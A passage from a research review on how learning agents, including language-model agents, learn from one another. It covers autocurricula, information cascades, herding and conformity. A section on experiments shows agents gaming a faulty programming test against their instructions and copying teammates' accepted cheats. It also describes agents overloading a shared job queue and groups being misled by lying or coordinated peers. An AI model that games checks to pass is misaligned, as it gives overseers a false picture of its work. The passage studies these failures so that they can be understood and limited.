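An expert can be too strong an opponent to learn from. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that a beginner trained only against a grandmaster would never win and so never receive a reward to learn from. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the sum in the update rule is again zero. A beginner that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games, so training can distinguish better moves from worse ones.

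As the players improve, each has to keep countering the other's latest strategy. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues compare this to cheetahs and their prey, which each become faster because the other does. This creates an autocurriculum, a series of problems that the agents set for one another. Since rivals tend to improve together, the problems stay at about the right difficulty without anyone planning them.

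Crowding can have a similar effect. In an earlier method called Malthusian reinforcement learning, groups of agents that earned more reward grew larger. The agents then had to compete for the same resources, which drove some of them to abandon mediocre strategies they would otherwise have kept.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues generalise from such cases. An agent normally has to choose between using the best behaviour it knows and looking for a better one. Among rivals, using that behaviour changes the situation for everyone else, and their responses give the agent new things to learn. If every innovation creates openings for further innovations, the process could in principle go on indefinitely. They call this compounding innovation and think it explains much of biological evolution and human culture.

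Rivalry alone doesn't guarantee that agents will keep discovering new strategies. In rock, paper, scissors, if one player always chooses rock, the other learns to choose paper. The first then learns scissors, the second learns rock, and the cycle repeats. Each player keeps facing a strategy that its last one can't beat, but after one cycle there is nothing new to discover.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite evidence that larger games have the same problem. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, only a small set of strategies remains useful as players become more skilled, and these strategies beat one another in a cycle. Many other groups of learning agents settle into an equilibrium.

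When rivalry stops producing new behaviour, copying cannot make up for it, because copiers can only pick up behaviour that somebody already performs. Copiers can also displace innovators, as in Rendell and colleagues' tournament. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues propose combining rivalry and copying with lasting relationships between agents, and with groups that give their members reasons to cooperate. They argue for such a system but do not build one.

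Competition can even reduce what agents achieve. When Ye and colleagues let agents attack one another, gaining 1 point for an attack and losing 0.5 for being attacked, the agents kept further apart and reached fewer achievements. This is a limited test of the idea, because agents had good reason to fight instead of making tools. An attack earned as much as an achievement, and agents could attack repeatedly but earn each achievement only once per episode.

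### Overfitting to training partners

Suppose two agents learn to pass each other in a corridor. After some collisions, both settle on keeping left and never collide again. A second pair, trained separately, learns to avoid collisions by keeping right. An agent from the first pair will collide with an agent from the second every time they meet. If half of all training runs end with left and half with right, agents from different runs will collide in half of their meetings. The agents have overfitted to their partners, and more practice with the same partners would not reveal the problem.

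The same thing happens with opponents. A player that has learned to answer rock with paper loses every game to a newcomer who always plays scissors. Playing all three at random, equally often, breaks even on average against anyone, but a player that meets only its latest rival has no lasting incentive to learn this.

To find such weaknesses, researchers have to test agents with partners they did not train with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced more than 80 test scenarios, covering problems such as sharing resources and dividing up tasks. Writing unfamiliar partners by hand would be laborious, so the designers trained many of them by reinforcement learning. Because the other agents are part of an agent's environment, new partners create a new test even when the place stays the same. The scenarios exposed weaknesses in standard training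 methods that training scores had not shown.

Varied training partners can reduce the problem. The agents behind AlphaStar, an AI player for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against several separate pools of opponents, each of which forced them to learn particular strategies. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues credit this with making the agents robust to diverse opponents, and AlphaStar came to rival champion players.

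Training with varied partners has also helped agents that have to cooperate. FCP, a 2021 method described in the 2022 preprint on cultural transmission, trained an agent for the cooking game Overcooked. Its developers first trained a population of agents through self-play, saving copies along the way. The new agent then practised with both the fully trained agents and the saved copies, so its partners had different habits and levels of skill. It worked well with human players, although it was trained without human data.

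The saved copies in FCP had stopped learning, but they still reacted to what the new agent did, unlike a fixed dataset of recorded games. An agent may therefore become good at working with strangers even if its training partners no longer learn, as long as those partners are varied enough. But FCP's human players joined the agent on the task it had trained on, so those tests show how it coped with new people, not new tasks.

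## Whether language-model agents gain from watching one another

Reinforcement-learning agents had to discover that other agents were worth watching. A language model starts further ahead because it can read what another agent did and how well it went, and then do the same. But reading and deciding take effort that the model could have put into its own search.

In September 2026, Jha and colleagues tested whether groups of language models gain from watching one another. The agents were not told to cooperate. Each worked on its own tasks, earned reward only for those, and could see what its peers were doing.

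### One budget for thinking, watching and acting

In Rendell and colleagues' tournament, an observation always took one round. A language model can use a few words or several pages to decide whom to copy, so the effort an observation takes depends on the agent. Jha and colleagues therefore gave each agent a fixed number of tokens per round for deciding how to learn, learning, choosing what to do, and doing it. An agent that thought for too long had no tokens left to act and earned zero for that round.

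Their main measure is the social advantage at matched cost:

ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C).

J(C) is the average performance of a group's agents once the whole group has used C tokens. The solo group has as many agents searching in parallel as the social group, but they can't observe one another. The social group therefore can't perform better just by having more agents at work. C includes every agent's tokens, so the tokens used to search for a discovery count once, and agents that copy it add only the tokens they use to copy and use it.

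Jha and colleagues call reward per token "efficiency", and call a group "effective" only if it beats independent learners that use the same number of tokens. A group can become more efficient just by stopping early, which they illustrate with two students preparing for an exam. One studies alone and scores 80% after five hours and 82% after ten. The other learns from a friend, stops after five hours and scores 80%. The student who worked alone earned 8.2 points per hour over ten hours, and the other earned 16. But both had reached 80% after five hours, so learning from a friend saved no study time.

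### Ten agents and twenty-five options

In the simpler experiment, ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option had a fixed average payoff, but individual payoffs were noisy. Before choosing, an agent could look at one peer's last choice and the resulting payoff. The allowance was 4,096 tokens per round, and unused tokens expired. The average payoffs came from an exponential distribution, as in the tournament, so by the formula given earlier, the best option would be worth about 3.8 times the average one.

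Jha and colleagues first checked that watching could help in this task, using two simple algorithms and no language model. The solo algorithm adds a bonus to each option's estimated payoff and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options it has tried less often. The social algorithm first uses the same rule to choose between itself and its nine peers as sources. If it picks a peer, it updates its own estimates with that peer's latest result before choosing an option. The social algorithm earned about 26 points more per agent over the 100 rounds, mainly because it found good options sooner. The gain persisted when payoffs changed every 25 rounds and weakened when they changed every 10, although both algorithms knew when the changes came.

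The language models did not show a gain like this. The table compares groups whose agents could observe one another with solo groups of the same model. The ± values are standard errors.

| Model | Total reward | Reward per token | Advantage at matched cost, in points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% | +0.14 ± 0.33 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% | +0.37 ± 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% | −1.24 ± 0.45 |

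After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the matched-cost differences is statistically significant, and of the falls in reward per token only GPT-OSS's is.

These results are weaker evidence against watching than they look, at least for Qwen and Ministral. By Jha and colleagues' rule of thumb, the smallest effect on total reward that eight runs could reliably detect is about 65 points for Qwen and 87 for Ministral. Either model could therefore have gained as much as the algorithm did without the experiment detecting it. The experiment found no gain large enough to distinguish from noise.

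The agents had been copying good options. In 93% of the cases where a comparison was possible, the option GPT-OSS copied was better on average than the best one the agent had found for itself. But the group soon settled on a few good options and stopped trying the rest, as in Rogers' paradox.

The other problem was that Qwen's agents sometimes used up their tokens thinking about whom to watch. Because of this, they made a valid choice in only 81% of rounds when they could observe, compared with 98% when working alone. Since total reward was nearly the same, they must have earned roughly a fifth more per completed round when they could observe. It looks as though watching improved Qwen's choices, but the rounds lost to extra thinking offset the gain.

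Jha and colleagues tried to fix each fault separately and applied the same fixes to solo groups. Reserving half the tokens for acting raised Qwen's completion rate by about 20 percentage points. Qwen and Ministral then did slightly better with peers than without, but GPT-OSS still did worse. The other fix blocked observation in a random 15% of turns and made the agent try an option it had neither used nor seen. GPT-OSS groups used more options, but again no model gained a reliable advantage from its peers.

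One reason is that the repairs also helped agents working alone. Forced search, the repair for narrow search, raised Ministral's reward by about 1.0 point per round in solo groups but only 0.3 in social ones. It also worsened the other fault by making Ministral's social agents run out of tokens more often. Even with plenty of tokens and options, an agent still has to judge when a peer's find is better than its own and when to keep looking.

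A further test used eight written procedures for scheduling jobs. At first, social agents could adopt better procedures from peers while solo agents had to keep the one they started with, and the social agents did better. When Jha and colleagues let solo agents acquire all eight procedures too, most of the advantage disappeared. The social agents had gained mainly from access to the procedures, which a stored library could have provided just as well.

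### Writing, copying and revising skills

Agents in the first experiment could find options but not improve them. Jha and colleagues next used skill files, which are written instructions that an agent reads before doing a task. An agent can rewrite a skill file without changing the underlying model, and a peer can copy the new version and rewrite it again.

Each condition had six groups of five agents. The agents worked on IFBench, a test in which each answer must satisfy several constraints that software can check. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a skill, measure a skill more carefully, copy a peer's skill, or leave its collection unchanged. The models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, were larger than those in the first experiment.

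At matched cost, groups whose agents could observe one another scored 0.14 percentage points higher than solo groups with GPT-OSS and 0.98 points higher with GLM. Neither difference is significant. GLM improved sooner with peers, and its accuracy averaged over the run was 1.3 points higher, though solo groups had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS learned no faster with peers but used about a third fewer tokens, because its agents copied in 36% of rounds and often did so instead of revising.

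Part of that saving came from the rules of the experiment. Each revision had to be tested on 100 training examples, while a copied skill already had a score. GPT-OSS thus became more efficient, but its results did not improve.

All the agents also learned from the same 100 stored examples, so a peer could pass on a better way of using them but no new evidence about the tasks. In the 25-option experiment, however, every peer's choice produced a new payoff. The test with skill files therefore had little chance of showing an advantage from new evidence, which is one of the main reasons to prefer a live source.

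Without a set schedule, GLM's agents did most of their copying early, which suggested that early copying might explain their faster start. To test this, Jha and colleagues gave every agent exactly four observations, either all in the first ten rounds or spread over the whole run. GLM's groups finished 2.4 points higher with spread-out observations than with early ones, and 3.0 points above solo groups. These figures compare final accuracy, not accuracy at matched cost. GPT-OSS showed a smaller difference in the same direction that could be due to chance. Peers need time to produce something worth copying. On the spread-out schedule, 96% of the skills that GLM's agents copied differed from the file every agent had started with, compared with 79% on the early schedule.

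The agents built on one another's work. At the end of the run, 83% of the skills in use in GPT-OSS groups and 57% in GLM groups had been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again by an agent. The five skills in use at the end descended from a single first revision in GPT-OSS groups and from 2.3 on average in GLM groups. In solo groups they descended from about five, as expected when five agents cannot inherit from one another. The narrowing did no visible harm within 49 rounds, but it would leave a group with few alternatives if the surviving lines of skills stopped working.

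Jha and colleagues also tested simple rules that decided when and whom to copy in place of the language model. One rule used past scores to choose between revising and copying a particular peer, and the other chose at random. Both used 76–78% fewer learning tokens than a program that searched alone, and their final accuracy was within about a point of that program's. At matched cost, GLM scored 1.6 points higher under the random rule than that program did, a difference that is significant before correction for multiple comparisons. The clearest sign of a social advantage in the skill-file experiment therefore came when the model wasn't deciding when or whom to copy.

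### Copying more than people do

If language models are poor at deciding what to copy, this should show when they play a game that people have also played. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) uses a search game from a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts. Sixteen players look for the highest point of a hidden landscape on a 101-by-101 grid. Each player has 15 turns and can see every location that three neighbours have tried, along with its score.

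He and colleagues ran the game with GPT-OSS-120B and with Bayesian search programs, which estimate the whole landscape from the points seen so far and then try the most promising place. They counted a choice as copying if it fell within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice.

| Players | Choices that count as copying | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 0.69 |
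| Model, standard instructions | 77% | 0.25 |
| Model, random first choice | 86% | 0.42 |
| Bayesian programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |

The Bayesian programs copied about as much as the model did, so frequent copying was not a fault in itself. Their copying was associated with high payoffs, while the model's was only loosely related to them. The measure of copying is rough, because it counts a player who stays put in a crowd as a copier. Under standard instructions, the model's agents were in a crowd from the start. They chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first turns, so sixteen agents learned no more from that turn than one could have learned alone.

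Adding one sentence to the instructions that told agents to choose their first point at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Changing who could see whom changed the payoff by less than 3 points. With standard instructions, groups came within a point of the maximum in 25–54% of games, depending on the difficulty of the landscape. The random start raised this to 62–76%, and the Bayesian programs reached 91–99%.

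The human players searched different landscapes, so their payoffs aren't comparable with the model's. All of the model's agents played with neighbours. The experiment is therefore about how this model copies, and doesn't show whether it would have done better alone.

### Teams that can check their progress

Groups of stronger models have done much better than independent agents when they share a goal. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents the same task and a shared folder for results, failures and scores. They told each agent to start with a different approach and to adopt a peer's only when measurements showed it was clearly better.

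On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents completed 8.0% of games. When five agents worked independently, at least one succeeded in 2.2% of games. Matching the teams' success rate took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. The gain came from only a few games, but in one of them teams succeeded 65% of the time, while all 64 solo attempts failed.

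Park and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a simple model. Suppose a task consists of m steps, and X_ij is the time that agent i would need for step j. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has done every step, while a team that shares each success moves on as soon as anyone completes the current step:

T_independent = min over agents of (X_i1 + … + X_im)

T_team = (min over agents of X_i1) + … + (min over agents of X_im).

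Suppose a task has ten steps that each take an agent an hour on average, with a constant chance of success at every moment. One agent would need ten hours on average, and the fastest of five independent agents would need about 6.6. Five agents that share each completed step would average 12 minutes per step and finish in about two hours. But if sharing makes all five follow the same line of search, they would need ten hours, longer than the fastest independent agent. If the task has only one step that anyone can check, a team has no advantage over independent agents, even when its members search differently.

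Teams gained nothing from communicating on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the official check runs only after the agents have finished. Pairs that communicated solved 60.7% of tasks, compared with 62.4% for two independent attempts, though Park and colleagues ran very few trials. Teams also lost their advantage in two of the puzzle games when five agents had to divide one agent's allowance of moves, and they got less far than a single agent.

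With time and a clear score, teams could pursue several lines of work and combine them. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. They got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human entry. Near the end, an agent whose version had fallen behind the team's best took the lead by combining part of that version with a peer's design. A group that had kept only its leading line of work, as GPT-OSS's skill-file groups nearly did, would have missed this combination.

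*CORAL* (2026), a system in which four agents share notes and past attempts, showed a similar pattern. A single agent improved more per evaluation, but the group reached better final scores.

Jha and colleagues got their negative results in controlled experiments with small and mid-sized models, and stronger models may be better at using what they see. Park and colleagues' agents also differed in having a common goal, instructions that kept them apart at first, and a reliable score. Running both set-ups with the same models would help separate these explanations.

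In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that how agents communicate also matters when a small Qwen model searches for formulas to fit scientific data. Every condition had 50 model calls per problem. Splitting the calls among ten independent searches, instead of using them all in one, gave the largest gain, cutting the error by about a fifth on the median problem and by much more on some. Five agents in a ring, each reading the previous agent's latest answer, had on average about twice the error of five independent agents.

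When everyone in a group could read everyone else's answers, the result depended on how Shi and colleagues picked the final formula. The group did not clearly differ from independent agents when the formula was the best fit from the whole run, but it did much worse when the formula was the best fit from the last round alone. A group can therefore find a good answer and then lose it, and anyone comparing only final answers would mistake this for a failure to search well.

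A fair comparison must also give independent agents a similar chance to find the same things. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They all had the same instructions, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Independent agents found 21, but they used only 6.5 million tokens.

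That is about ten flaws per million tokens for the coordinating agents and three for the independent agents, but the two groups did not search the same code. Anthropic assigned the independent agents to the core directories of each project, while the coordinating agents could look anywhere and found about half of their flaws outside those directories. Within the core directories, the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw. Freedom to search where flaws were plentiful may therefore explain much of the difference, and independent agents could have been given that freedom too.

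The coordinating agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which might have helped them in ways this comparison can't isolate. They missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so the two groups together found more than either did alone.

### Selection across generations

A group of agents can also improve without any agent deciding whom to copy, as long as something removes the less successful agents and copies the rest. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which groups of 12 agents played a giving game. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, so everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own resources. The richer half survived to the next generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

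Over ten generations, giving rose strongly in three of five groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell slightly in all five groups running GPT-4o, and groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable rise. The starting point seemed to matter, since the three Claude groups with strong rises gave away 50–54% on average in the first generation, while the other two gave 44% and 47%.

All these models are now old, and the result has two possible explanations. Generous agents may have prospered and passed on their strategies, or Claude may tend to write a more generous strategy whenever it rewrites one, in which case giving would rise no matter which agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and could not rule out the second explanation.

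Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds and differed only in their written instructions. Each answer, right or wrong, earned 100 units. In one market, a wrong answer also cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each output token cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with instructions reworded from those of one of the five most profitable agents. A third, neutral condition had no money, and the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

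| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Selection may not explain the market's whole rise in accuracy from 37% to 94%, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where success made no difference to survival. That smaller rise isn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that the model tends to make instructions more thorough when it rewords them. Selection did affect accuracy, since final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from that in the neutral condition. It probably accounts for more than the 27 points between the neutral condition's 67% and the market's 94%, because the neutral condition replaced agents more than twice as often, which gave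 rewording more chances to raise accuracy.

The agents never learned how the market paid, received no feedback and had no memory. When tokens cost money, an agent that used 309 per answer lost about 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth round. Agents whose instructions happened to discourage them from writing out their working lasted longer, and the market copied them although they were nearly always wrong. Filtering improved what the market paid for, which did not include accuracy.

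The neutral condition also provides a baseline for the loss of lineages. By the last round, its agents descended from an average of 6.7 of the 20 founders through chance alone, which biologists call drift. The average was 5.1 founders in the market that fined mistakes and 1.3 in the market that charged for tokens. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

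## How errors and bad habits spread among learners

In the market that charged for tokens, selection spread wrong answers. Errors can also spread without selection, among agents that each have their own evidence and use it sensibly.

### Information cascades

In an information cascade, each agent in turn follows earlier choices and ignores its own evidence. Economists set out the theory in 1992, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work that followed.

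Suppose two restaurants open side by side and one is better. Diners arrive one at a time, each with a private tip about which one to choose, and each tip is right two times in three. Diners can see where everyone before them went, but not what tips those people had or whether they enjoyed the meal. A diner whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own tip.

The first diner follows their tip. The second also follows their own, because even a tip that disagrees with the first diner's choice leaves the evidence balanced. If the first two pick the same restaurant, the third has two tips in its favour and at most one against, so they join the first two whichever restaurant their own tip favours. The fourth diner therefore learns nothing new from the third's choice, and the fourth and everyone after them are in the same position as the third.

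Both of the first two tips are right with probability 4/9 and wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two diners start afresh. When a pair finally agrees, the chance that it has picked the worse restaurant is

(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

The thousandth diner is therefore wrong one time in five. Watching the others helps, since a diner who ignored them would be wrong one time in three, but almost all of the thousand tips go unused. In the version that Bikhchandani and colleagues analyse, undecided diners toss a coin, which makes the second diner's choice less informative, and 2 in 7 cascades end in the wrong choice.

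The diners could instead vote on their tips before anyone sits down.

| Diners voting | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 21 | 6% |
| 101 | Less than 0.03% |

An endless queue is only about as accurate as a vote among five people.

The queue can be wrong more often when the first diner has better information. Suppose everyone knows that the first diner's tip is right 68% of the time, slightly more often than theirs. The first diner's choice now outweighs a contrary tip instead of balancing it, so everyone follows the first diner, and the queue is wrong 32% of the time instead of 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such people fashion leaders. They mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior so that the juniors could not follow the seniors.

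Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on a lead of only two tips. One published review against the popular restaurant would make the next diner's own tip matter again. The diners in this example never hear how the meal was, whereas in Rendell and colleagues' tournament, performing a behaviour revealed its payoff, so agents soon dropped bad choices.

### Language models that follow the count

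In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues looked for herding with a design borrowed from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unknown songs. Their agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read the lyrics and recommended the ones they liked. For each of 13 models, the experiment had 17 separate worlds of agents. In one world, the agents could not see one another's choices. In eight, they saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and in the other eight, the list was also sorted by that number.

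When agents chose independently, two random halves of the same population gave each song nearly the same share. When agents could see the counts, worlds with the same model and the same songs ended up with different favourites. With sorted lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models.

People herded too, but they tended to recover. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with visible counts, popularity moved closer to independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. For the models, the average change with sorted lists was close to zero.

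More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level, so newer models may do better than most of those tested. The comparison with people is also loose, because people listened to the songs and the models read lyrics. Herding also depends on how agents learn about others' choices. When *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated an earlier herding test as a round-table discussion instead of showing the agent a tally of votes, herding shrank considerably and in some set-ups vanished. According to the paper, frontier models had recognised what the original test was about.

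### Copies that make the same mistake

A vote works for the diners because their tips are independent. Copies of one model may all be wrong for the same reason, and then a vote among them repeats the mistake. Keeping the copies apart doesn't help, because they can make the same mistake without any contact.

Anthropic repeatedly saw agents make the same choices in its August 2026 experiments. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". These coincidences are mostly harmless, but others caused problems. Agents sharing a job queue each set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but together they blocked the queue. In one run, they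 made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, give a formula for how many independent agents a team is really worth. In its simplest case, N agents are worth

N / (1 + c(N − 1)),

where c is larger the more the agents overlap. If c is 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of agents is worth more than five. In other cases the formula has no ceiling, and larger teams keep gaining, though often slowly.

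Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own agents did, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### How group size changes what a group agrees on

A bias that agents share can matter more in a large group than in a small one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents each pick one of two words, gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, then switch partners. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings, so its memory has just 1,365 possible states. The researchers could therefore record how a model would choose in each state, then simulate very large groups without calling the model again.

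A few chance matches at the start can lead a small group to agree on either word, but in a large group chance averages out and the model's bias determines the result. Beyond a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size was 2 for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another, so a test with 24 agents may not show what a much larger group would do.

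The group's choice could also differ from what its members first preferred. Agents running Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" on their first move, but the preference reversed in groups of six or more. A reversal is possible because moves after the first depend on how the model reacts to its remembered successes and failures, and it may react differently to the two words. Some groups developed a strong preference even though their members started with none.

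Flint and colleagues call this collective misalignment, by which they mean a gap between the group's choice and its members' preferences, which needn't involve any conflict with human values. The four models they used are now old.

Group size has a different effect when agents see everyone's opinion, not just a partner's. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence tended to stay the same or grow in larger groups, while the agents' own bias had less effect.

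Groups can still be tested. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) predicted how far posts would spread through a network from measurements of a single agent. The predictions worked only if those measurements included how the agent responded to the number of its contacts that had already shared the post.

### Too trusting and too stubborn

If copied errors are the danger, the obvious advice is to trust others less. Two of Anthropic's experiments show the difficulty with that.

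In the first, an agent had to make a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that any source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report. The agents were not suspicious enough, and their accuracy fell as that rate rose. Claude Mythos 5 held up best, at around 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

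The second experiment used a "hidden profile", a puzzle from research on human groups. Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats. They all know the same three good things about the first flat and the same one about the second, and each also knows another good thing about the second that nobody else knows. Each agent therefore knows three points for the first flat and two for the second, but together they know five for the second. They can find the better flat only if they mention their private facts and take one another's seriously.

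Groups of four agents running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The groups mostly settled on the answer that the shared facts supported. They should have given more weight to a lone member with new information.

An instruction to be more sceptical might help with the lying scout but would make the hidden profile harder to solve. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured this trade-off in 23 open models. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading that its peers all agreed on a different answer. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, models abandoned 23% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test and 71% on a test of factual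 recall.

Hussain and Nielbo then tried several published methods for helping models keep correct answers when their peers are wrong. Each method that did so also made the model reject more good corrections. The strongest, called Reflection, increased the share of correct answers kept by 7.9 percentage points but reduced the share of good corrections accepted by 15.3 points. It would therefore improve accuracy overall only if right models faced wrong peers about twice as often as wrong models faced right peers.

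The trade-off is hard to avoid because the model faces the same disagreement whether the others are right or wrong. Making it more or less trusting therefore changes its response in both cases. To do better, it needs further evidence about who is right. Asking models to reason step by step before answering gave them that evidence on subjects where they could work out the answer, improving resistance by 7.2 points and openness to correction by 9.6. On hard science questions and factual recall, where their reasoning was unreliable, it improved one but worsened the other.

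Peers may mislead learners more easily than they correct them. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared the effects of unanimous and divided peers on four small models. The models changed 16% of their correct answers to wrong ones when peers were divided, and 63% when peers were unanimously wrong. Unanimously right peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 33% to 52%. Part of this difference is probably because the questions a model gets wrong at first tend to be harder.

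### Cheating that passes from agent to agent

The wrong answers in those tests did not benefit the models. An error should spread more easily if it appears to work. Reward hacking is an error that always appears to work, because it means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if a task was impossible.

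In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed their teammates' latest submissions and whether the visible tests had accepted or rejected them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Only cheats could earn the "accepted" label in the file, so an agent that copied what had succeeded would copy a cheat. A third of the team agents also cheated in the first round, before the file held any examples, because their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The same sentence led 30 of 68 agents to cheat even when they worked alone.

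Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably play a part. Agents treat acceptance as permission to cheat, which is why the label makes such a difference. The code also shows them how to cheat, and an agent that has seen only failures may use a method that passes, regardless of its label.

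How long the habit lasted depended on what the agent could still see. On a second problem with an empty file, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The experiments didn't train any of the models, so they don't show what would happen if accepted cheats entered a training set.

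Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but no agent cheated on the second problem. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of that gap may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its neighbours to cheat too.

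Warnings helped if they came early. After an honest agent explained in the team chat that the test was faulty, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and behavior varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold elsewhere, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

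### Choosing what a live learner sees

Someone who wants to mislead learners through a live source can exploit the same weaknesses. Two false choices at the front of the queue have more effect than a hundred further back, because if the first two diners work for the worse restaurant and nobody suspects it, every later diner will follow them, whatever the tips suggest.

People can sometimes recover from an error that has spread among them. In a 2008 sequel to Music Lab, Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts showed visitors an inverted popularity ranking. Many songs kept their false popularity, but Hashemi and colleagues note that the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

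The best-known case in AI is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. It was designed to pick up the style of the young people who talked to it. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the worst posts were messages that users had told Tay to repeat, so the episode is weak evidence about what Tay had learned. But it showed how quickly a hostile minority can corrupt the output of a system that responds to anyone.

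Language-model agents are open to subtler pressure. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that an agent's accuracy fell when the group trying to mislead it was larger, had more capable members, or made longer arguments. A fixed dataset can also contain planted material, but engineers can inspect it before training, whereas they have to keep checking a live source because it can change.

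### What limits the spread, and what it costs

One remedy is to limit who can see whom, so that one bad start doesn't decide the whole group's choice. Suppose the diners form five separate queues, and each queue's choice counts as one vote. Each queue still settles on the worse restaurant one time in five, but the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time.

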